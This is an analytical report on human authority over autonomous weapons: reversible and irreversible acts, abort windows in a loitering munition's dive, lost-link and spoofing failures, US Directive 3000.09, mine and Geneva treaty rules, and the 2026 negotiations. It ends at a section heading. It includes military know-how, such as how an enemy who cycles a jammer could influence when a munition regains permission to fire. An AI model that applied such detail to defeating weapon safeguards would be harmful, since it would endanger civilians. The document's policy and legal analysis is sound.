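# Reversible and irreversible authority in autonomous weapons: how the distinction is defined, encoded and tested

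## What an autonomous weapon may do alone, and which acts can be undone

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, can find and attack a target without anyone choosing that target or approving the attack. Some air-defence systems, a few drones and at least one naval mine have worked this way. The software in such a weapon also does many things that hurt nobody, such as flying the aircraft, holding it over a point, following a vehicle with a camera and turning for home. Armed forces can therefore leave some acts to the software and keep others for a person. One obvious way to divide them is to separate acts that someone can still undo from those that nobody can, such as detonating a warhead on a truck. Official texts rarely use those terms. They mostly classify weapons by what the operator does, which is a related but different question.

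### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

No definition of an autonomous weapon is generally accepted, though one nearly is. Lundgren and Wood call it the standard view in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) and take their model wording from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). On this view, an autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has already selected. It may still track, time the shot and steer to impact by itself, so a homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen tank is semi-autonomous even though nobody guides it after launch. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, which means they select their own targets while a person watches and can stop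 an engagement.

The order of target selection and activation helps distinguish semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from a Washington think tank, describes the user of a semi-autonomous weapon as choosing a target before activating the weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon is activated before a target is selected. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, which entered service in 1979, was activated before a target was selected. Crews anchored it in deep water and switched it on. It then listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and could release a torpedo with no further human action.

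Hardware alone does not determine a weapon's category. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each target. Changing only the drone's settings or orders would move it from one category to the other.

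Lundgren and Wood also find a flaw in the definition's use of "can". Read strictly, the word excludes a weapon that is temporarily broken, so a rule based on the definition would stop applying to a weapon when it malfunctioned. They would add "if properly functioning" so that the definition depends on the weapon's design rather than its current condition.

### Authority and permission

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, distinguishes legal authority from a weapon's permission state. Commanders and operators hold legal authority. The weapon has only a permission state, which is the set of actions its code and circuits allow it to carry out at a given moment without fresh human input. Talk of "authorised" weapons tends to merge the two.

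What a commander has authorized can differ from what the software permits. The software may block a strike that the commander lawfully ordered because the satellite signal has been lost. A programming error may also leave weapon release enabled after the commander's order has expired, so the weapon can fire when nobody has the authority to fire it.

Writers disagree about whether authority given in advance covers what a machine does later. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, observes that every autonomous weapon by definition acts for some time without human intervention, and proposes that commanders authorise the later actions beforehand through "advance control directives". In a second essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli argues that when a system acts by default under nominal supervision, anything it finishes before a person could intervene happened, in practice, without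 authority. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Devitt has in mind a commander who set terms, and Oktenli one who set none and relied on a supervisor to react in time. The question is harder when a commander set terms but the facts changed before the weapon acted.

### Three meanings of "reversible"

An act can be reversible in three senses: someone can recall the order while the system is still carrying it out, the equipment and its surroundings can be restored to their earlier physical state, or the act leaves no lasting harm once it is over. Everyday acts, such as turning a camera to the left and back again, are reversible in all three senses, so nobody needs to ask which one a rule relies on. With weapons, an act can be reversible in one sense but not in another.

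A loitering munition is a small drone that circles over an area and then dives on a target with a built-in warhead. An operator can often still call off the attack after launch, and Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, add that in some cases the operator can also recover the aircraft. The Israeli Harop and Delilah, however, destroy themselves when a mission is aborted, according to FORCE's *Pin Point Accuracy*, an undated magazine article and a weak source. If so, calling off their attack avoids casualties but still destroys the munition.

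An operator can switch off a jammer, which drowns out radio signals, and the airwaves clear at once. But if an aircraft has lost its navigation and crashed in the meantime, switching off the jammer does not bring back the aircraft or the people in it. Lundgren and Wood note more generally that electronic warfare endangers people by disrupting navigation and identification, and that its users often cannot confine it to military objects. A non-kinetic attack is therefore not necessarily reversible. Giving away information can also be irreversible. An operator can silence a radar or radio, but an enemy who has detected its signal still knows the direction it came from.

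The most useful test of what software may do alone is whether the action is reversible, meaning that a person or a device can stop or undo it before it causes lasting harm. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo the harm afterwards. By this test, losing a cheap drone is a cost, usually a tolerable one, and not a lasting harm. Oktenli is one of the few writers to use these terms directly. He would let a system collect more sensor data or reposition on its own, because the stakes are "low and reversible", and would require a person to explicitly authorise a strike that risks irreversible harm. This sorting is sensible for the cases he picks, but low stakes and reversibility do not always go together. A jammer near an airport, for example, is easy to switch off even though the stakes are high.

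He also raises a difficulty for any such sorting, since a check that examines each act separately will pass every step of a harmful sequence if each step is harmless on its own. Moving to a better viewing angle is reversible, and so is passing a vehicle's position to an artillery unit, yet the two together may end in a barrage that no one can call back.

### A loitering munition from launch to impact

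The detect-to-engage sequence, or kill chain, is what soldiers call the path from first detection to attack. A common version, which Lundgren and Wood use, has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Software can be autonomous in some steps and not in others, and it matters which ones. Letting software follow a truck that a person has already identified raises fewer worries than letting it find the truck.

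Loitering munitions lengthen this sequence. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) treats the ability to wait as their defining feature, because it gives the operator time to decide when and what to strike. Steve Gitlin of the manufacturer AeroVironment described the usual routine for his company's Switchblade in The War Zone's *We Talk Killer Drones and the Future of Unmanned Warfare*. The operator launches it from a tube, watches live video, marks a target on the screen and arms the warhead, and the onboard computer then flies the final attack. This account gives the normal order of steps, but it comes from the manufacturer, and Bode and Watts warn that outsiders cannot easily verify how much control operators exercise.

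The times in this example are invented. A munition launches at 0:00 and flies for eight minutes to its search area. It searches for twelve minutes, finds a vehicle of the right type and tracks it for one minute. At 21:00 the operator approves the attack and the dive begins. The dive lasts 12 seconds and can be aborted until 3 seconds before impact.

| Step | Time (illustrative) | What someone can still take back | What stays changed | Class |
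|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0:00 | The attack, not the launch | The munition is spent, unless the model can land | Depends on the model and on having safe ground to divert to |
| Transit | 0:00–8:00 | Route and destination | Battery charge | Reversible |
| Search | 8:00–20:00 | The search | Battery charge; any signal an enemy has picked up | Reversible in most cases |
| Track | 20:00–21:00 | The track | Positions already sent to other units | Depends on who else acts on the track |
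| Approval | 21:00 | The approval, until 21:09 | Nothing yet | Reversible while the abort works |
| Dive, first 9 seconds | 21:00–21:09 | The attack | Height; the munition too, if it cannot climb away | Depends on the link, the height and what lies below |
| Dive, last 3 seconds | 21:09–21:12 | Nothing | The outcome is fixed | Irreversible |
| Detonation | 21:12 | Nothing | Death, injury, destruction | Irreversible |

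The point of no return is the last moment at which a person or the system can still prevent the harm. Here it falls at 21:09, three seconds before impact, because pulling out of a dive takes time and height. At an assumed 50 metres per second, the weapon travels 150 metres in those three seconds. The abort window, which runs from the decision to engage to the point of no return, lasts nine seconds here, but the operator cannot use all of it. If it takes two seconds to recognise a child in the picture and press the button, and one more for the command to arrive and take effect, anything that first appears on the screen after 21:06 appears too late for the operator to abort.

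The 12 seconds and the 3 seconds in this timeline are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy, but real figures exist for its early part. AeroVironment (2025) advertises the Switchblade 400 with eight minutes to a target 20 kilometres away and 27 minutes of loitering. At 35 kilometres, the flight takes 20 minutes and leaves 15 for loitering, so a more distant target leaves less time to decide. In The War Zone's *Flying a Suicide Drone From the Back of a Marine Corps UH-1*, a tester describes repeatedly locking a Hero 400EC munition onto floating hulks and metal containers, starting the final attack and breaking it off during the dive, before impact. AeroVironment (2017) lists a "wave-off/recommit capability" on an earlier Switchblade, which lets an operator cancel an attack and then resume it.

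Removing the approval step from the example changes the human role more than the table suggests. If the software started the dive on its own while a person watched, the operator could intervene over that target only during those nine seconds, six of them usable. Policy is moving in this direction. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April to envisage systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

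### When holding fire does harm

Doing nothing when in doubt is mostly right for the munition in the example. Breaking off uses some battery charge and may lose the aircraft or the chance to hit that vehicle, although soldiers who were counting on the strike may suffer greater harm. Oktenli recommends this default for high-stakes actions, with the system waiting for a set time and aborting if no authorisation arrives.

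When missiles are fired at a ship or a base with a crowded barracks, a decision to hold fire can also become irreversible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a missile comes over the horizon 24 kilometres from a ship, travelling at 300 metres per second. It will arrive in 80 seconds. If the ship must launch its interceptor at least 20 seconds before that, the crew has 60 seconds to decide. If eight missiles arrive together and one officer approves every shot in turn, that leaves 7.5 seconds for each. After the 60 seconds, it is too late to reverse a decision to hold fire, and the harm that follows is as lasting as any that a weapon causes.

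CNAS traces the US interest in automated air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945. The land-based Patriot and ship-based Aegis systems, both in service since the 1980s, have automatic modes for raids that would overwhelm human operators. Directive 3000.09 reflects the same logic in its definition of failure, under which minimising risk does not mean never engaging a target.

A protective action, one meant to keep people, the platform or the mission safe, may be reversible or irreversible. Turning away or returning to base can usually be reversed, but firing an interceptor cannot, and if the radar track was a friendly aircraft, the defenders have killed its crew. CNAS notes that Patriot and Aegis can revert quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are flying in the defended airspace. Even a correct interception can kill, because debris may fall on inhabited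 areas, as Lundgren and Wood point out. In the ship's case, both choices can end in irreversible harm, so someone has to compare how likely and how large each harm is.

### Degraded states

Everything so far assumes that the link works and the data are accurate. In a degraded state, communications, navigation, sensing or computing has failed, is impaired or cannot be trusted. Five kinds of degraded state matter most, and software detects some of them far more easily than others.

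- Lost link. The munition and its operator can no longer exchange messages. Software can detect complete silence by counting missed messages, though silence does not reveal whether the cause was a hill, a jammer or a destroyed control station. A one-way failure is worse: video still reaches the operator, whose screen looks normal, while commands no longer reach the munition.
- Missing or false navigation. Jamming removes the satellite signal, and the receiver reports the loss at once. Spoofing replaces the signal with a counterfeit, so the receiver reports good reception and a wrong position. Comparison with motion sensors or camera images can expose a sudden jump, but a slow drift may pass.
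- Impaired sensors. Smoke or a dirty lens lowers the quality of the image, which software can measure. A decoy leaves the camera in perfect order and produces a sharp picture of the wrong thing.
- Stale data. The information was true when someone gathered it. A time stamp shows its age but not whether the world has changed since. Just Security imagines a swarm of drones sent against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier and that has scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is then unclear whether the original approval covers a lone tank nearby.
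- Computer faults. A separate timer can catch a processor that freezes. A processor that keeps running and produces wrong answers is much harder to catch, above all if the same processor runs the check.

Losing the link can make the point of no return come earlier. If the connection fails at 21:04, four seconds into the dive, the munition can still physically pull up for another five seconds, but the operator can no longer order it to. It then follows its lost-link behaviour, the fallback action that designers or mission planners set beforehand. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the larger Switchblade 600 could continue to pursue a selected target after losing the connection. Designers can also counter jamming by giving a munition more autonomy. Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly select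 and attack targets without any operator contact.

A munition can also regain permission to attack too soon. Oktenli describes one that has correctly lost this permission under jamming, then receives one clean position update, a few seconds of steady tracking and a brief return of its link. If the software restores full permission as soon as each reading crosses its threshold, an enemy who switches a jammer on and off can influence when the weapon may fire. He proposes that the munition keep the permissions its evidence still supports, such as navigating, tracking or returning, and regain the rest only after the evidence has lasted or an independent source has confirmed it. This helps with faults the software can measure, but a well-made spoof or decoy makes every reading look normal from the start, so nothing triggers the software to withdraw permission.

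## What laws, treaties and military directives require

The main US directive on autonomous weapons and the relevant treaties do not classify a weapon's acts by whether someone can still undo them. They use substitutes, such as whether an operator had already selected the target, whether the force is lethal or kinetic, and whether a person can end the attack. The older treaties on mines add another, which is whether the weapon makes itself harmless after a set time. Small differences in wording determine what a weapon may do after its operator loses contact with it.

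### Directive 3000.09 in its 2012 and 2023 versions

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, made administrative changes in 2017 and replaced it in January 2023. The directive is internal policy that binds the US armed forces and the offices that buy their weapons. Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard does not require a person to approve each attack. Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Neither version covers mines, cyber operations or unarmed platforms.

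The clauses in this table come closest to a reversibility rule.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or degraded communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not engage targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator" | No equivalent clause |
| An engagement that cannot stay within its limits | The limit is a timeframe. Beyond it, the weapon must "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input" | The limits are a timeframe, a geographic area and other constraints. Beyond them, the weapon must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" |
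| Supervised local defence | No senior review when defending crewed platforms and installations, provided the weapon does not select humans as targets | No senior review for the same tasks against materiel, nor for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel | No senior review; the text gives "some forms of electronic attack" as an example | No senior review; the example is gone |

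The 2012 clause on lost communications, which the Department of Defense left unchanged in 2017, barred a weapon from choosing its own target after its link failed, but did not require it to stop or require that anyone still be able to abort the attack. A drone could continue against a truck that an operator had already selected, even though nobody could call off the attack, but it could not pick a different truck.

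The removal of the 2012 clause in 2023 matters mainly when a weapon behaves in a way nobody intended. The Department of Defense now exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if its designers intend no mode in which it would work autonomously. A drone programmed to find its own targets after losing its link has such a mode, so it needs senior review, as it would have under the 2012 version. But suppose a drone loses its link and a fault makes its tracker jump from the selected truck to a bus. The 2012 clause required a design that prevented this. Under the 2023 version, the drone still counts as semi-autonomous, and only a general duty to minimise the probability and consequences of failures applies. The directive lists communications degradation, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure, but testers have less to check under a general duty than under a specific prohibition.

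The 2023 version is stricter about engagements that overrun their limits, largely because it replaces "seek" with "obtain". Read literally, the 2012 wording allowed a munition with a failed communications link to "seek" input by sending a request that nobody received. The 2023 wording requires the munition to obtain an answer or end the engagement. The added geographic limit also helps, because a munition can check its position against a boundary more easily than it can determine whether an old order still makes sense, at least while its navigation is accurate.

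The 2023 directive, however, weakened the sentence that introduces this requirement. In 2012 testing and training had to "ensure" that weapons behaved as required, but in 2023 they only had to provide "sufficient confidence" that they did. The new wording is more realistic about what tests can achieve, but it sets a lower standard. DoD Manual 5000.101 covers operational tests of such systems. Neither version of the directive defines "terminate", which could mean climbing away, flying home or diving into a field, none of which a munition can do in the last three seconds of its dive.

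Supervised local defence gets lenient treatment because, as with the ship under missile attack, waiting can get people killed. The 2012 exemption followed that reason closely, since it covered only platforms and installations with people on them, under attacks that were time-critical or numerous enough to saturate the defences. The exemption that the Pentagon added in 2023 for uncrewed vehicles and vessels has neither condition. If nobody is aboard the ship under attack, holding fire may mean losing only the ship, though other forces may depend on it. The operator must still be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and the exemption is limited to materiel targets. But in ordinary military usage an aircraft is materiel even when it has a crew, so the exemption could allow a weapon to kill people to protect a machine.

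These exemptions remove only the senior review. The weapons still need testing and a legal review, and the rule on ending engagements still applies. When there is an urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for other weapons. The 2012 waiver clause expressly excluded the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 clause has no such exclusion, although a separate paragraph still requires a legal review.

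### The directive's status at the end of 2026

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. The word "apparently" is necessary because omitting a phrase from a memo does not delete it from a directive. The directive's 2023 version includes the requirement in several paragraphs, and it expressly cancelled the previous version.

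Later documents treat the directive as existing policy. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That order would make little sense if the directive had lapsed. A week later *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, called the directive the Pentagon's primary one on autonomous weapons and warned that the update could signal a major change. Just Security was still debating the directive's definitions in late July.

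The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. At the end of 2026 the replacement was either overdue or not yet public, so the 2023 version, including its human-judgment requirement, was probably still in force.

Programme offices may not follow such policies closely. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four reported requirements that did not match the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample was small and included early-stage projects and some that were not weapons, so it cannot show how common these gaps are. The tenets come from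 a 2021 memo, and the review's director, Alissa Czyz, noted that a memo is not a department instruction. Directive 3000.09 carries more weight, and the principles it incorporates include the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

The other changes of 2026 mostly favour speed. The revised targeting doctrine reported by NDTV states that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo of 28 September tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone weapon and sets a target of ten days for legal reviews. It does not change the rules on operational use. In a second memo two days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations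 for a command dedicated to autonomous warfare. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army also wants to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028. Neither memo changes what software may do without a person, but both will bring more weapons to that limit sooner. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval does not make them law.

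### Mines that must disarm themselves

Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, but the treaty rules on mines are much older than the directive and in some respects more exact. Mines that drifted loose during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 went on sinking merchant and fishing vessels after the fighting ended. In response, Hague Convention VIII of 1907 set rules for automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Article 1 prohibits unanchored ones unless they become harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless when they miss their target.

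The one-hour clause is an early rule on lost-link behaviour, requiring a drifting mine to become inert within an hour of the loss of control. The convention does not require anyone to identify the ship, and a drifting mine can sink a ferry within that hour. An anchored mine may stay live for longer, because Article 3 requires belligerents only to do their utmost to make it harmless within a limited time. The wording on mines does not cover CAPTOR, the American mine that detected submarines by sound, because it was not a contact mine, but the wording on torpedoes does cover the torpedo inside it.

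Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1996, applies the same idea to land mines through numerical limits. The strictest limits apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance, and to hand-laid ones outside marked and guarded areas. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 activated mines still works as a mine after 120 days. If 1,000 out of 10,000 activated mines fail to self-destruct, the backup must therefore disable at least 990 of them.

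Directive 3000.09 contains no such failure rate. An engineer can test a batch of mines against the protocol's figures, but testers must choose their own figure for the directive's "sufficient confidence". The protocol's weakness is that it limits only how long a mine stays dangerous. A compliant mine can kill a farmer on its second day in the ground, and nobody can intervene to stop it.

The protocol also uses the word "irreversible", but applies it to disarming a munition rather than to the harm the munition causes. It defines self-deactivation as making a munition inoperable through the "irreversible exhaustion of a component", such as a battery. A munition disarmed this way does not regain permission to attack each time an enemy pauses its jamming, because the enemy cannot recharge a flat battery inside a mine. The weapon's owner cannot bring it back into use either, which is acceptable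 for a mine but less so for an expensive drone that has lost its signal behind a hill for ten seconds.

### The duty to call off an attack

Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, comes closest in treaty law to imposing a general duty to abort. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the objective is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The duty covers attacks with any weapon and continues after the order to attack. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it.

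A duty to cancel helps only if somebody learns of the problem and can still act. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that the duty extends only to those with "the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack". On that reading, an operator has no duty to cancel if the link has failed or if they see a child too late to stop the attack. A designer who leaves out the abort function could therefore leave operators with almost no duty to cancel.

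Another part of the same article narrows this loophole. Those who plan an attack must take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If a commander has two suitable munitions and only one can break off its dive, the article is a reason to choose that one wherever civilians might walk into view. It does not oblige a state to buy the better munition.

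The law also leaves unsettled to whom the problem must become apparent. Software might detect a red cross on a roof while no person is watching the video. The law applies to people, and according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), the UN's position is that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. If "apparent" means apparent to a person, a detection that the munition never transmits triggers no legal duty. A careful commander would avoid the question by setting the software to break off the attack when it makes such a detection. Breaking off needs no fresh human approval because the worst result is a lost shot.

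### Countermeasures and China's termination test

Reversibility is more explicit in the law of state responsibility. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that an injured state uses to press another state to stop its own breach. Article 49 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility requires that countermeasures "as far as possible" allow the injured state to resume performing the obligations in question. The International Court of Justice had held more bluntly, in its 1997 judgment on the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros dam project, that a countermeasure must be reversible.

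The condition that countermeasures be reversible has limited use for weapons. Article 50 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility rules out countermeasures that involve the threat or use of force, so the condition could apply to jamming or some cyber operations, but not to a missile strike. Reversibility here mainly means that the state can resume its legal obligations. A state that jams another's broadcasts can do this by stopping, whatever damage the jamming has done. In its commentary, the Commission acknowledges that a state cannot always reverse every effect, but adds that irreparable damage could turn a countermeasure into a punishment.

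China has come closest to making the ability to stop an autonomous weapon a test of whether it is acceptable. Its 2022 working paper for the CCW expert group proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five characteristics of them: a lethal payload, no human control at any point in the task, no way to terminate the weapon once it has started, indiscriminate killing, and an ability to learn that takes the device beyond human expectations. Under the proposal, "acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time.

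The five characteristics seem to be cumulative, so a weapon is not unacceptable merely because nobody can stop it. It must also kill indiscriminately, which existing law already prohibits, and evolve by itself. Almost no weapon an army would want meets all five. The definition of an acceptable weapon is far more demanding. It requires that the weapon can be suspended "at any time", which excludes any munition whose dive has a point of no return. The paper does not classify the many weapons that fall between the two definitions, including most loitering munitions with an abort that works until the last few seconds or until someone jams the link.

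### Cases that the substitutes sort wrongly

"Non-kinetic" is a poor guide to reversibility when the target is in the air, since a jammed aircraft may crash. A weapon built to jam armed drones over a town can still be exempt from the senior review, even without a supervising operator, if it also counts as non-lethal, because the drones are materiel. A warning shot into empty sea is kinetic but does no lasting harm.

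A blinding laser is the clearest example of a non-lethal weapon that does irreversible harm. CCW Protocol IV bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, which it defines as "irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision". This treaty already singles out an injury partly because nobody can undo it, even though the victim survives. Directive 3000.09's exemption excludes this case because it covers only materiel targets. Conversely, an interceptor that destroys an uncrewed drone over open water may hurt nobody, though it uses as much lethal force as one that hits an airliner.

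A "previously selected" target may no longer be a lawful one by the time of the attack. If an operator selects a truck outside an ammunition depot and the link then fails, the truck could drive to a clinic and begin to unload wounded people. Even the strict 2012 clause allowed the attack to go ahead, because the truck was still the selected target. The 2023 version would stop it only if the clinic lay outside the permitted area or the permitted time had run out. A further problem arises when the operator selects a place, because software may then choose the target. In the July 2026 drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), operators reportedly directed the drone to the station and software chose what to hit there.

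Each weapon in a group can be "terminable" even when the operator cannot stop the whole group. Suppose ten munitions dive at the same moment, each with the nine-second abort window, two-second reaction and one-second command delay of the earlier example. If one operator checks them in turn, the first abort takes effect after three seconds, the second after five, the third after seven and the fourth after nine. The other six munitions hit their targets, although the operator could have stopped any one of them. An artillery shell is not terminable once it leaves the barrel, but few people object to it for that reason, because a gunner has just aimed it and it lands within a minute or so.

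A rule closer to reversibility would specify how late a named person can stop each attack and how many attacks that person may supervise at once. It would also require the weapon to break off if the link fails before that point. The 2023 directive's rule on ending engagements covers parts of this, but a link failure alone does not trigger it while the munition is still within its time and area limits.

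### The 2026 negotiations in Geneva

An international rule of this kind would most likely be a new protocol to the CCW, under which 128 states decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons adopted its final report, also by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes the report's core as "elements for an instrument" that could serve as a basis for negotiations, and Prompt Media notes that the report leaves the legal form open. The group's drafts of 2024 and 2025 centred on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That phrase is about as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", although "control", unlike "judgment", suggests that someone can still intervene after launch.

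Before the Review Conference of 16 to 20 November, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which relies on the Guardian, attributes the delays mainly to Russia. It also counts Ukraine, which is fighting a war with such weapons, among the states that supported or would accept a protocol.

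Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the talks ended on 21 November with states giving the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument at the UN General Assembly a month earlier. That number is higher than InfoCom's 100 partly because an instrument need not be binding.

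Under the new mandate, states have moved from discussing the subject to drafting a text, but the mandate doesn't require any state to fit an abort function or to make a weapon break off an attack when its communications link fails. Any one of the 128 states can also block the result in 2028. According to InfoCom, some observers therefore want states to prepare for negotiations outside the convention.

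### Judgment before launch or control during the attack

The diplomatic dispute reflects a disagreement about when a person has to exercise judgment. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who ran the Pentagon office responsible for Directive 3000.09 when the 2023 version appeared, defends judgment exercised beforehand. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), which he wrote with Paul Scharre, describes a person who makes an informed and conscious decision to use a weapon. That person knows enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful, is properly trained, and uses a weapon that engineers have tested. None of this requires a live link after launch. The paper also warns against defining control so strictly that most weapons in past wars would have failed the definition. Archers, for example, could not recall their arrows, and nobody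 steers a homing missile after firing it.

Human Rights Watch and the ICRC reply that the user of an autonomous weapon knows less about the strike than an archer does. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The judgment of someone who launches a loitering munition may have to remain correct for half an hour over ground that nobody is watching, compared with a few seconds for an archer's.

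The longer an attack lasts after launch, the more likely a civilian is to arrive before it ends. Suppose civilians arrive at a given spot at random, on average once an hour. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−*t*), which is about 0.3 per cent for a 12-second dive and about 28 per cent for a 20-minute search. The hourly rate is invented, and the real one would be far higher in a market and far lower in a desert. A careful decision at launch can therefore be sound for a short attack but worthless for a long one in the same place.

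Defenders of prior judgment can accept this and propose tighter limits. A commander who confines the munition to two square kilometres of open sea for ten minutes has already settled most of what a later check would settle, and the 2023 directive limits time and area for that purpose. Such limits work only as well as the commander can forecast conditions inside them. They work badly in a town, and they fail if spoofing causes the munition to misplace the boundary.

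Critics propose different remedies. Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. The ICRC would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans. For the rest, it has since 2021 proposed limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and supervision that lets people intervene and switch the weapon off in time. A ship's missile-defence system could meet these requirements without anyone approving each shot. The ICRC's position and the 2023 directive are therefore closer on weapons that attack objects than the public debate suggests, but they remain far apart on weapons that select people.

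Jamming is the hardest problem for critics who want control throughout the attack. If a weapon may strike only while its link works, an enemy with a jammer can prevent every strike, and armies under pressure will be tempted to remove the requirement, as Russia reportedly did with the V2U. The critics can reply that losing a strike is usually tolerable, and that Article 57 already requires commanders to accept such losses by calling off attacks that turn out to be wrong. That reply is convincing for a munition hunting a truck, but much weaker for a ship's crew with 60 seconds to decide. Both versions of the directive give such crews the most latitude by exempting local defence.

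## How safety standards block arming and release

A rule against firing without approval cannot stop a short circuit from firing a weapon. Armed forces therefore also fit devices that physically block arming and release, and engineering standards set maximum failure rates for those devices. The standards classify a weapon as safe or armed, but rarely address whether anyone can undo what it does next. They set strict limits on accidents, such as a shell exploding in the barrel, but a weapon that meets all of them can still attack the wrong target.

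### From a software decision to an explosion

Suppose a drone carries a small guided bomb. Once an operator or the software has decided to attack, the drone's computer sends the bomb its target and a command to prepare. A separate circuit opens the bomb rack's hooks, and the bomb falls. Its fuze senses the fall and arms once the drone is far enough away. At the target, the fuze fires a small, sensitive detonator, which sets off a booster charge, which sets off the main explosive. On a missile, igniting the rocket motor replaces opening the hooks.

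An interlock can stop this sequence at any step. Software can withhold the command, a switch can cut the power to the rack, and a metal barrier in the fuze can keep the detonator's blast from reaching the booster. The US Air Force's safety rules for nuclear weapons list authorization, prearming, launching, releasing, arming and targeting as separate critical functions. For rocket motors, the US standard *MIL-STD-1901A* requires the ignition system to block arming until there is a valid launch or a confirmed intent to launch.

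Interrupting the sequence before release keeps the bomb on the drone, and someone can still decide whether to drop it. After release, a fuze that stays safe prevents detonation, but the bomb still hits the ground at speed and may lie there unexploded.

### How a fuze recognises a real launch

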